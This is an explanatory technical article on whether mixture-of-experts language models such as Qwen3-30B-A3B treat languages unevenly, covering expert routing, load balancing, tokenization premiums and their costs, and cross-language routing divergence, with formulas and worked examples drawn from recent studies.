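# Whether sparse language models allocate computation unevenly across languages and user groups

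## How a sparse model spends computation on a sentence

A sparse language model stores many more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than it uses for any one piece of text. The usual form is the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each layer of an MoE model holds many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token (a word or a fragment of a word). A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Because the text determines which experts run, two languages can use largely different parts of the same MoE model, and so can two groups of people who write the same language differently. Some users might therefore get less out of the model than others. Uneven use of the experts may also be one reason models refuse harmful requests less consistently in languages with little training text.

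Most new models with a public design are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 93 models dated 2026 (up to 23 November), of which 71 are MoE. The other 22 are dense, and none has more than 33 billion parameters. The gallery doesn't record how much each model is used, and it omits models whose developers keep the architecture secret, so the share of everyday conversations that run through an MoE model is unknown.

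The running example here is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025 with downloadable weights. It is no longer a leading model, but researchers who study multilingual routing have examined it closely. Its design is also still in use. Raschka lists a research model from November 2026 with the same 48-layer backbone.

### From text to experts

A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens. Qwen3's tokenizer starts from bytes, so it can handle any script, and joins byte sequences that often occur together into a vocabulary of 151,669 entries. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in a language that was rare in the tokenizer's source text may be split into several. The average number of tokens per word is called the tokenizer's fertility.

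Each token then becomes a vector of 2,048 numbers and passes through 48 layers. In every layer an attention step mixes in information from the earlier tokens, and after it comes the MoE part. A small learned component, the router, multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix and gets one score for each of the layer's 128 experts. The eight experts with the highest scores run. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score, and passes the result on. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives the general formula. Let $x$ be the token's vector, $r_i$ the router's weights for expert $i$, $N$ the number of experts, and $S$ the set of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. With a plain dot product as the score, it reads:

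$$a_i = r_i \cdot x \quad (i = 1, \dots, N), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{a_j}} \quad (i \in S)$$

$$\text{output} = x + \sum_{i \in S} w_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of expert $i$, $w_i$ is its weight in the sum, and $E_i(x)$ is its output for the token. In a toy layer with four experts, $k = 2$, and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two do not run for this token, no matter how close their scores are to the top two.

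Language affects the formula's output only through $x$, which carries traces of the script, the word and its context. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pairing of tokens with experts settles early in pre-training and often depends little on the surrounding text. The mix of languages in the training text therefore considerably influences this pairing.

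Many MoE models add an expert that processes every token regardless of the router's choice. Qwen3 has no such expert (Qwen, 2025), so everything its experts contribute to a token depends on which experts the router chooses.

### Stored and active parameters

Qwen's model card lists 30.5 billion parameters in total and 3.3 billion "activated". The total is the number of stored parameters, all of which are held in memory, and the activated count is the number of active parameters, which are the ones used to process one token.

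The dimensions of the network show where the two figures come from. In this architecture, as *Function Over Form* (2026) describes it, each expert has an inner width of 768. An expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 768, which makes about 4.7 million parameters. There are 128 × 48 = 6,144 experts, and together they hold about 29.0 billion of the 30.5 billion parameters. A single token runs 8 × 48 = 384 of them, or about 1.8 billion parameters. The remaining 1.5 billion (attention, routers and the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back) belong to both counts. Li's approximation for a model without always-on experts gives the same result:

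$$P_{\text{active}} \approx P_{\text{dense}} + \frac{k}{N} P_{\text{routed}} = 1.5 + \frac{8}{128} \times 29.0 \approx 3.3 \text{ billion}$$

All experts have the same size and $k$ is always eight, so every token requires the same expert arithmetic, whether it is English, Hebrew or computer code. This amounts to roughly 1.8 billion multiplications and as many additions per token. The router can select about 1.4 trillion different sets of eight experts in each layer, and they all use the same amount of computation.

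Attention needs more computation as the preceding text gets longer, so a sentence that breaks into more tokens also uses slightly more computation per token. Some MoE systems give each expert a fixed number of places and drop surplus tokens, which then skip that expert and can receive less than their full share of computation. Li counts software that drops no tokens as part of the usual large-model design in 2026. A few recent models also vary the number of working experts from token to token. But in a model with fixed $k$ and no dropped tokens, no language gets less expert computation per token than English. If such a model treats languages unevenly, the cause must be how many tokens a message needs, which experts those tokens reach, what those experts have learned, or what developers later remove from the model.

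### Effective capacity

A model can do the same amount of arithmetic on two inputs and still handle one better, because its effective capacity can differ a lot between them. Effective capacity is the part of the model's stored skill that it can apply to a given input.

A sparse model's performance depends on its stored parameters as well as the computation it does per token. Qwen trained a dense model with 14 billion parameters on the same data as Qwen3-30B-A3B. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the dense base model scored 81.05 and the MoE base model scored 81.38 with less than a quarter of the active parameters. This is probably because each token is processed by the eight most suitable of 128 experts. If so, a token sent to eight unsuitable experts still uses a full 3.3-billion-parameter pass but benefits much less from the model's 30.5 billion stored parameters.

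Bandarkar and colleagues identified the middle-layer experts that a model activates unusually often for English text on a task, then made the router favor those experts when the model did the same task in other languages. Accuracy typically rose by 1–2% across three models and more than 15 languages. In one of the better results, accuracy on mathematics problems in Bengali rose from 77.6% to 82.4%. The intervention changed which experts ran but not how many, so it increased the model's effective capacity. The small gains suggest either that misrouting explains only a modest part of the gap between languages or that this way of correcting it is crude.

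### Load balancing

A router tends to keep choosing the same few experts unless something prevents it. The experts it picks early get more training updates and improve, so it picks them even more often. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), the paper that brought sparse expert layers to large language models, Noam Shazeer and colleagues added terms to the training objective that penalise uneven use of the experts. The models they trained without any such term did much worse. Developers also want balance because they spread the experts over many processors, and one overloaded expert delays all the others.

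The version now in common use is the load-balancing loss, which Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write as

$$\text{LBL} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. The sum grows when the experts with the most tokens also have the highest probabilities, so reducing it moves probability away from busy experts. An alternative does without the extra loss. It adds a small bias to each expert's score at the moment of selection, and raises or lowers the bias according to how busy the expert has been. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports better balance and better performance from this method in models of 1 and 3 billion parameters.

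With either method, the choice of text over which the load must be even matters a great deal. Developers split each training batch across many processors, and most open-source training code used to compute the loss separately on each processor's portion. Each portion holds only a few sequences, often all from the same kind of source, so the loss pushed the router to spread even a single page of code over all the experts. Qiu and colleagues pooled the counts $f_i$ across processors so that only the whole mixed batch had to balance, and specialised experts then appeared. Many experts ran on more than 20% of the tokens in mathematics, whereas under the old method no expert had passed 15% in code, mathematics or English literature.

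In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, computing the balance over 512 sequences instead of 4 also raised the MMLU score from 41.6 to 43.5 and the score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, from 41.9 to 45.0. In a 15-billion-parameter model, C-Eval stayed at about 64. To test whether the variety of the text or the number of tokens was responsible for the gains, the team computed the balance on small random samples from the whole batch. These worked almost as well as the full batch, so variety mattered more than the number of tokens.

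Qwen3 uses this whole-batch balance, which lets experts specialise in code or mathematics. By the same logic, it lets a language with a small share of the batch concentrate in a few experts. As an extreme example, suppose 95 of every 100 training tokens are English and 5 are Hebrew. With eight experts per token, the 100 tokens fill 800 places, so perfect balance over 128 experts means 6.25 places each. If all five Hebrew tokens use the same eight experts, Hebrew fills five places in each of those experts. English can fill the remaining 1.25, along with all 6.25 places in each of the other 120 experts. Every expert then carries the same load, so the balancing loss does not push Hebrew to use more than 8 of the 128 experts.

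English tokens could not crowd into a few experts in this way, because a language that makes up a share $s$ of the tokens must use at least $sN$ experts if the load is to be even. For English in the example, that is 122 of 128. For a language with 1% of the tokens, $sN$ is only about one, so the effective minimum is the eight experts that every token needs anyway. Balancing the load over a mostly English mix therefore forces only English to spread across most of the experts. Bandarkar and colleagues propose much the same explanation for their finding that tokens within a non-English text tend to share experts more than tokens within an English text do. The arithmetic shows only that an even load permits such crowding. How much occurs depends on what the router learns and has to be measured in each model.

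### Resource levels

Researchers call the amount of training text available in a language its resource level, and usually grade it high, medium or low. The grade does not depend on the number of speakers. Qwen trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, including Hebrew, but Hebrew's inclusion gives little indication of how much Hebrew text was used. Hebrew's share is clearer for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, an MoE model of similar size. Its training text covered 15 main languages besides English. Hebrew was one of four additional languages, with text from only two sources, Wikipedia and a filtered web collection.

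The grades have no fixed boundaries. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) classes Hebrew as low-resource because it makes up a small share of the pre-training text. The paper puts Japanese in the same class, although far more text exists online in Japanese than in Hebrew. Languages such as Bambara, spoken mainly in Mali, are at the far end of the range. The models that Bandarkar and colleagues studied answer reading-comprehension questions in these languages hardly better than chance. Results for "low-resource languages" in one study may therefore not apply to those in another.

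### Senses of "uneven"

An MoE model can be uneven across languages in at least five ways, and each needs its own measure.

| Sense | What differs between languages | What one can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per message | How many tokens the same content takes, and so how many passes through the experts | Tokenization premium: tokens needed in one language divided by tokens needed for the same text in English |
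| Access to the experts that hold a skill | Whether tokens reach the experts that do the work in English | Routing divergence: how differently two languages distribute the same content over the experts of a layer |
| Breadth of experts used | Whether a language's tokens spread over many experts or few | Usage entropy: the spread of tokens over the experts of a layer, in bits |
| Stored capacity | How much of what the model holds serves the language | Number of experts that one language dominates or that several share; scores beside those of dense models |
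| Computation skipped or removed | What a language loses when a model runs fewer experts on some tokens, or when developers delete experts to save memory | Experts run per token; scores before and after deletion |

The second and third senses, and partly the fourth, concern effective capacity. The first concerns only the amount of arithmetic, and there the disadvantage comes from receiving more of it. A language that needs twice as many tokens for the same message gets twice the expert arithmetic, and its speakers wait longer and may pay more. Using few experts does not always mean using them unequally across languages. Bandarkar and colleagues found that the first layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model with 16 experts per layer, activates the same few experts for every language they tried, including English, so breadth in that layer is low for all of them.

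## How many tokens each language needs

A model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B does the same amount of expert computation for every token, so the expert computation for a message depends on how many tokens the tokenizer splits it into. The same content can take ten or more times as many tokens in one language as in another.

### How tokenizers are learned

Most developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a compression method in the 1990s. BPE starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) gives the example "she_shakes_shoes", where the underscore stands for a space. The pair "s" and "h" occurs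 three times, more than any other, so "sh" becomes a unit. The next two merges produce "_sh" and "es", which reduces the original 16 characters to nine tokens: sh, e, _sh, a, k, es, _sh, o, es.

Each merge joins the pair that is most frequent in the whole sample. In a mostly English sample, most merges therefore form English words and word parts, and text in languages that are rare in the sample remains in short pieces. The usual text encoding, UTF-8, also puts many scripts at a disadvantage. It stores a plain Latin letter in one byte but a Devanagari or Burmese letter in three, so a tokenizer that starts from bytes needs two merges to form one of those letters. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found that the tokenizers of GPT-4 and of Qwen2.5, the predecessor of Qwen3, produce about one token per character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi.

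A large vocabulary does not reduce the number of tokens a language needs if few of the entries cover that language. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) compares how six tokenizers split Ukrainian legal terms. Qwen3's tokenizer, with about 151,000 entries, splits the word for "responsibility" (vidpovidalnist) into nine pieces: v, i, d, pov, i, d, aln, i, st. Llama 3.3's tokenizer, with 128,000 entries, splits it into four: vid, povid, al, nist. Over 12 such terms, Qwen3 averaged 6.6 tokens per term and Llama 3.3 averaged 3.6.

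Unequal training text is only one cause of the differences in token counts, so giving every language an equal share of a tokenizer's training text would not equalise them. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language. Even when training text and vocabulary size were equal, token counts for the same translated sentences varied widely. One reason is that most tokenizers never merge across a space, which raises the count for languages that spread the same content over many short words. Allowing such merges lowered the counts and narrowed the differences between languages. Languages also needed different vocabulary sizes to reach the same compression. Some differences remained after allowing these merges and adjusting vocabulary sizes, because languages differ in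 how long their texts are and in how many bytes each character takes.

### Fertility and the tokenization premium

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, works well for comparing two tokenizers on the same text but poorly for comparing languages, because their words carry different amounts of content. Arnett and colleagues cite a single word of Eastern Canadian Inuktitut that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". If a tokenizer splits that word into 12 tokens and the English sentence into six, fertility is 12 in Inuktitut and 1 in English, but the Inuktitut speaker needs only twice as many tokens to say the same thing. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so its fertility also depends on the convention used to count them.

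The tokenization premium avoids this problem because it compares token counts for the same content. If a text has $T$ tokens and $W$ words, its fertility is $F = T/W$, and the premium of language $L$ over English is

$$\text{premium}_L = \frac{T_L}{T_{\text{en}}} = \frac{F_L}{F_{\text{en}}} \times \frac{W_L}{W_{\text{en}}}$$

In the Inuktitut example this gives 12 × 1/6 = 2.

Some published premiums compare fertility, the number of tokens per word, without adjusting for how many words each language uses. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) divides Amharic's fertility by English's and gets 7.36 on GPT-4o's tokenizer. Churchill and Skiena divide token counts instead, using the same tokenizer and sentences from the same collection, and get 5.91. The two results would agree if the Amharic translation had about a fifth fewer words than the English. A ratio of fertilities overstates the extra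 tokens needed by a language that uses fewer, longer words than English and understates them for one that uses more, shorter words.

A very low premium can also be an artefact. Churchill and Skiena report a premium of 0.29 for Chinese on the tokenizer of T5, a Google model from 2019, and suppose that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. But they count only ten three-byte characters in that vocabulary, and nearly all Chinese characters in everyday use take three bytes. The tokenizer probably replaces most of the text with a marker for unknown characters, which uses few tokens but loses the content. Tokenizers that can fall back on single bytes, including those of Qwen3 and GPT-4o, avoid this loss.

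### Premiums on current tokenizers

Most audits use FLORES-200, a collection of sentences that professionals translated into about 200 languages. Churchill and Skiena report the highest premium for Shan, a language spoken mainly in Myanmar. Shan needs 19.1 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3, 15.1 times with Llama 3's and 8.1 times with GPT-4o's. The premium fell proportionally more for larger languages. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, it fell from 7.5 to 1.6 for Hindi and from 4.4 to 1.5 for Hebrew. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's tokenizer for GPT-5.

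In November 2026 Arimbur and colleagues measured nine tokenizers on 25 combinations of language and script from India. A selection of their premiums follows.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 4.43 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 5.04 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 7.02 | 3.77 | 1.46 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 9.73 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
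| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 8.93 | 6.44 | 1.81 |
| Mizo (Latin script) | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.94 | 1.95 | 1.78 |
| Median of all 25 | 4.98 | 1.82 | 4.54 | 3.00 | 1.53 |

The figures for Qwen2.5 are probably close to those for Qwen3, whose vocabulary has only four more entries. The DeepSeek-V3 figures also apply to DeepSeek's V4 models, which split plain text into tokens the same way. Sarvam-30B, from India's Sarvam AI, has a premium of at most 2.5 for all 25 languages, so the high figures for other models reflect what their developers chose to put in the vocabulary. Doubling the vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not reduce the number of tokens Santali needs. Mizo, which has little online text, needs more tokens than English even though it is written in Latin letters.

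The script people type in also affects the number of tokens. On Qwen2.5, Hindi in Latin letters takes 43% as many tokens as the same text in Devanagari, but on GPT-4o's tokenizer it takes 8% more. Two people who write the same Hindi sentence to the same model in different scripts can therefore get very different amounts of computation.

Open-weight models' tokenizers are often less efficient than GPT-4o's in languages other than English. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) compared explanations of Python errors in Bengali and English. Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. They infer that commercial providers have invested more in languages other than English than the makers of open-weight models have.

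Newer open-weight tokenizers are an exception to that generalisation. In Somide's June 2026 audit of 19 African languages, the average ratio of fertilities was 2.38 for Google's Gemma 4, 2.46 for Meta's Llama 4 and 2.63 for Qwen3, all slightly below GPT-5's 2.70. The ratios varied widely by script. For African languages in Latin script, GPT-5 had a lower ratio (1.79) than Gemma 4 (1.99) or Qwen3 (2.17). For Amharic, which does not use Latin script, the ratio was 7.36 on GPT-5 and 2.47 on Gemma 4. GPT-5's highest ratio was 8.92, for N'Ko, a West African script used for Bambara and related languages.

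Ovcharov measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, on parallel text in European languages with six tokenizers. The average ranged from 1.23 in English to about 3.1 in Greek and Maltese. These numbers allow a fair comparison of tokenizers within one language, but they are not premiums. Qwen3's tokenizer used 5.73 tokens per Greek word and Llama 4's used 2.29, so the same Greek text takes two and a half times as many tokens with Qwen3. For Ukrainian, the figures were 3.62 and 2.16.

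### What a premium costs

By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3.3 billion active parameters, so each token requires about 6.6 billion operations. An English sentence of 25 tokens, close to the FLORES-200 average, requires about 165 billion. A translation with a premium of 2 takes 50 tokens and about 330 billion operations. If Hindi has the premium of 4.43 measured on Qwen2.5, the Hindi version takes about 111 tokens and 730 billion operations. The model then runs an expert about 42,500 times for the Hindi version, compared with 9,600 times for the English one.

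The extra computation can be useful. Arnett and colleagues mention an experiment in which models answered better after processing extra "pause" tokens. In Hindi, though, the model probably uses much of the extra computation to reassemble letters into words.

The extra tokens raise users' bills where providers charge per token. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of a customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats on GPT-4o at list prices. It came to about 57,000 rupees in English, 103,000 in Marathi and 284,000 in Odia. The estimate assumes chats of a fixed length and replies in the user's language. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the language does, since the English bot would cost 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam's larger model.

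Delay grows in the same proportion, because a model writes its answer one token at a time. People who run an open-weight model at home avoid the bill but still face the delay. A high premium also shortens the usable context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, because developers set that limit in tokens. Roy and colleagues calculated that a 128,000-token window on GPT-4o holds as much content in Bengali as 82,000 tokens hold in English. According to Somide, such a window holds 13.6% as many words in Amharic as in English. Based on the premium of 5.91 from token counts, it would hold about 17% as much content.

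Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, give a much steeper estimate, in which twice the tokens means four times the training cost. Their reasoning is that attention relates each token to all the earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the length. But attention is only part of the cost. For a text of $n$ tokens the total is roughly

$$C(n) = a\,n + b\,n^2$$

where $a$ covers the experts and all other work that is the same for every token, and $b$ covers the comparisons between tokens. Doubling $n$ multiplies $C$ by something between 2 and 4, and for a short message the factor is close to 2. Developers usually train on sequences of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens simply means twice as many sequences and about twice the cost.

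### Whether high fertility lowers accuracy

Lundin and colleagues also tested whether models do worse in languages with high fertility. They used AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in five subjects, translated by native speakers into 16 African languages. For each of ten models and each subject, they fitted a straight line predicting accuracy in a language from its fertility. All 50 lines slope downward. The slope was statistically significant in 24 cases, where fertility explained between 24% and 52% of the variance in accuracy. In 14 of the 50, it explained less than 10%. Twelve slopes remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and in those 12, each additional token per word went with a loss of 8 to 18.5 percentage points in accuracy.

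The fifty downward slopes are weaker evidence than fifty independent results would be, because the same languages appear in every regression. A few languages with both high fertility and low accuracy would tilt all the lines together. Fertility could also predict accuracy without affecting it. A language that is rare online gets few entries in the vocabulary, which raises its fertility, and gives the model little text to learn from, which lowers accuracy. The authors acknowledge that their data cannot separate this explanation from a direct effect of fertility.

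The accuracy gap between languages can change even when fertility stays fixed. The same study tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a tokenizer, but R1 was designed to reason at length before it answers. The average gap between English and the African languages was 34 points for V3 and 23 for R1, a reduction of about a third.

Somide found no relationship between the ratio of fertilities and GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 African languages (a correlation of 0.04). Amharic had by far the highest ratio, 7.36, and an average accuracy of 59%. Wolof had a ratio of only 1.52 but an accuracy of 37%, probably because the model had seen little Wolof. These results conflict with the Token Tax study less than they first appear to, because for GPT-4o Lundin and colleagues found a significant slope in only one of the five subjects, and it was not significant after the correction.

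Separating the effect of the tokenizer from the effect of scarce data requires models that differ only in their tokenizer. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers, keeping the architecture and the mix of 31 languages fixed in the main comparison. They measured how well each model predicts text in bits per byte, which can be compared fairly across tokenizers and is better when lower. In every language, changing the tokenizer shifted the score more than changing the random seed did. The shifts were larger for languages with a smaller share of the training text. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training sample made the model worse at that language in all 31 cases.

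Within a language, tokenizers with higher fertility tended to give worse models. Part of the reason is that every model trained on about the same number of tokens, so models with more compact tokenizers trained on more text. When the team adjusted for the amount of text, better compression, a related measure, had a significant benefit under only one of four adjustment methods.

A further experiment gave the languages with the least training text the largest shares of the tokenizer's sample. Tamil received the largest share, which should have given it more and longer tokens, but the model's predictions worsened more for Tamil than for any other language. Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn what the additional tokens mean. The decline was about half as large when the training text contained no repetition. Splitting a language's text into fewer tokens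 therefore does not reliably help unless the model also has enough text to learn from.

*TokSuite*, a similar experiment by Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), tested how well models cope with typos, missing accents and other everyday variations. The team trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. With typos and similar noise, the models lost 21% of their accuracy in the other languages and 15% in English. One reason is that a small error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Neither fertility nor the ratio of token counts between languages explained which tokenizers were most robust. The most robust one had learned its 32,000 entries from English text alone, although its model scored lower on the clean questions. The model whose tokenizer works on single bytes, and so has the highest fertility,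 was also more robust than most.

The controlled experiments suggest that the choice of tokenizer affects how well a model handles a language, especially a rare one, but that fertility alone poorly predicts the size of the effect. Most of the accuracy gap in the Token Tax study could still come from scarce training text.

Both teams trained dense models of about one billion parameters. Splitting words could do additional harm in an MoE model, because earlier research cited by Bandarkar and colleagues found that the router's choice for a token often depends little on the surrounding text. When Qwen3's tokenizer cuts a Ukrainian word into nine pieces, the router makes nine choices in each layer. In the early layers, it may base most of them on one or two letters that also occur in thousands of unrelated words. Experiments on dense models cannot show whether the router sends those fragments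 to less suitable experts.

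## Whether languages reach the same experts

Researchers can check whether a sentence reaches the same experts in Swahili as in English by recording the router's scores in an open-weight model. Translations of a sentence use different experts near the start and end of the network and more similar ones in the middle. Languages that a model handles badly tend to share the fewest experts with English in those middle layers. This low overlap is probably more a symptom of poor understanding than its cause.

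### Measuring routing divergence

Bandarkar and colleagues measure the overlap with a quantity called routing divergence. For each token in a layer, they turn the router's scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights cover all the layer's experts, including those that do not run. They average the weights over the tokens of a sentence, do the same for its English translation, and compare the two averages. Averaging removes the need to match words one to one, which is often impossible between languages. If a sentence has $T$ tokens and $p_t$ is the list of weights for token $t$, the average is

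$$q = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It takes the midpoint $m$ of the two averages $q$ and $q'$ and measures how far each of them lies from it:

$$\text{JSD}(q, q') = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i q'_i \log_2 \frac{q'_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{q_i + q'_i}{2}$$

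The result is 0 when the two averages are identical and 1 bit when they have no expert in common.

Suppose an early layer has four experts and an English sentence has two tokens, with weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1). The average is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). The Swahili translation averages (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5), so the midpoint is (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3). Only experts 1 and 4 contribute to the sums. Each sum is 0.5 × log₂(5/3) + 0.1 × log₂(1/3) = 0.21, so the JSD is also 0.21. The table adds a middle layer in which the Swahili weights are closer to the English ones. For simplicity, the English average is the same in both layers.

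| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | JSD from English, in bits | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| Swahili, early layer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Swahili, middle layer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.07 |

The last column corrects for a difference between layers. Routers in later layers usually concentrate their weight on fewer experts, and this concentration can raise the JSD by itself. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore divide by an upper limit that depends on how concentrated the two distributions are:

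$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{JSD}(q, q')}{\log_2 N - \frac{1}{2}\left(H(q) + H(q')\right)}$$

$N$ is the number of experts, and $H$ is the entropy, which measures in bits how widely the weight is spread. In the early layer of the example, both entropies are 1.69 bits, so the divergence is 0.21 / (2 − 1.69), or about 0.67.

The measure misses some differences because it compares averages. If a model sent English nouns to expert 1 and English verbs to expert 2, and did the reverse for another language, the averages could match even though each type of word went to a different expert in each language.

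### Divergence by layer

Bandarkar and colleagues measured how far routing in 12 languages diverges from routing in English, using translated sentences from FLORES-200. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, a small model trained almost entirely on English text. In Qwen3, divergence is high in the first and last layers and much lower in between for every language. The other models show this pattern less cleanly. In Phi-3.5-MoE, it appears only after the first two layers. In OLMoE, it is clear only for French and Chinese, which the model can partly handle.

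In *RA-MoE*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found the U-shape in other MoE models, on questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The pattern fits earlier research on dense models, which suggests that the first layers convert text from each language into a largely shared internal form and the last layers convert it back.

In the middle layers, greater divergence from English is associated with poorer reading comprehension. Bandarkar and colleagues compared divergence with accuracy on Belebele, a set of multiple-choice questions about FLORES passages. The correlation was between −0.95 and −0.80 in OLMoE's middle layers and between −0.60 and −0.40 in gpt-oss-20b's, with Qwen3 and Phi-3.5-MoE in between. With 12 languages, a correlation of −0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.83 to +0.10, so the result for gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence by itself. For Bambara, on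 which all four models score close to chance, divergence is high in every layer.

Related languages also use similar experts. Even in the middle layers, Bengali's routing diverges much less from Assamese than from French. A language might therefore score well and route like English partly because it resembles English. But when the team measured divergence from French or Chinese instead, the patterns were similar and only slightly weaker, so resemblance to English explains only part of the correlation.

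The high divergence in early layers may depend on the mix of languages in training. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) trained OLMoE further on 35 billion tokens, divided evenly among seven languages. Each language's tokens spread over more experts, and routing became largely independent of language in the early and middle layers, although the researchers had expected the languages to separate. Divergence was lowest in the first layer and rose mainly in the last ones. The result comes from one small model, so larger models with a similar mix could behave differently.

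The tokenizer also seems to affect which languages share experts. In the last layer of the retrained model, Khandelwal and colleagues found that language pairs with more tokens in common were routed more similarly (a rank correlation of −0.56 between token overlap and routing divergence). Language family predicted routing much less well. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and use similar experts. English and Dutch share only about 9%, and their routing diverges even though both are Germanic.

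### Language-shared and language-exclusive experts

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, sorted the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B by the languages that use them. In each layer, they took the 15 experts that each of ten languages uses most often. They then calculated each language's share of an expert's use:

$$W_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{f_i^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell'} f_i^{(\ell')}}$$

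Here $f_i^{(\ell)}$ is the fraction of tokens in language $\ell$ that go to expert $i$, and the sum runs over all ten languages. An expert is language-exclusive if one language's share exceeds 0.4, and language-shared otherwise. For example, an expert that runs on 30% of Swahili tokens and 3% of the tokens in each of the other nine languages has a Swahili share of 0.30/0.57, or 0.53. It counts as exclusive to Swahili, even though the other languages together make up the remaining 0.47. If it ran on 10% of the tokens in each of the other languages, the Swahili share would be 0.25 and the expert would be shared.

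Exclusive experts are common in the early and late layers and rare in the middle, which matches the U-shaped divergence. English and Chinese, which dominate Qwen3's training text, have many of them, as do Swahili and Bengali, the two low-resource languages in the study. The other six languages (German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Arabic) have few, although Qwen3 handles them well. Chen and colleagues conclude that these six benefit from experts they share with English and Chinese, and that Swahili and Bengali have less access to those experts.

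The choice of languages probably explains part of this contrast. If German, French and Spanish use an expert equally, each accounts for at most a third of its use, which is below the 0.4 threshold, so the expert counts as shared. Swahili and Bengali have no close relative among the ten languages, so they can pass the threshold more easily. Adding Assamese to the study would probably turn some of Bengali's exclusive experts into shared ones.

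### Language experts and task experts

If the experts that specialise in mathematics also specialised in English, speakers of other languages would be unlikely to benefit from them. To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues measured how often each expert runs on English mathematics or medical text and subtracted how often it runs on general English text. For example, an expert that runs on 45% of the tokens in mathematics and 10% in general text scores 0.35. They scored experts on other languages in the same way, subtracting how often each runs on the English version of the same sentences. At a threshold of 0.3, no expert in any of the four models specialised both in a task and in a language other than English.

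The complete separation could be due to chance, because such highly specialised experts are rare. In a later experiment, the team selected only 22 mathematics experts from the 3,584 in Qwen3's middle layers, and strongly multilingual experts are also uncommon in those layers.

Deng and colleagues offer more direct evidence that languages can use the same task experts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 routed experts per layer, they listed the eight experts in each middle layer most associated with solving mathematics problems, separately for English, Chinese and Spanish. On average, the lists for two languages shared about five experts, while random lists would share about one. The English lists for mathematics and general-knowledge questions shared fewer than one. The mathematics experts also received nearly the same total weight in all three languages (17.5% to 18.4%).

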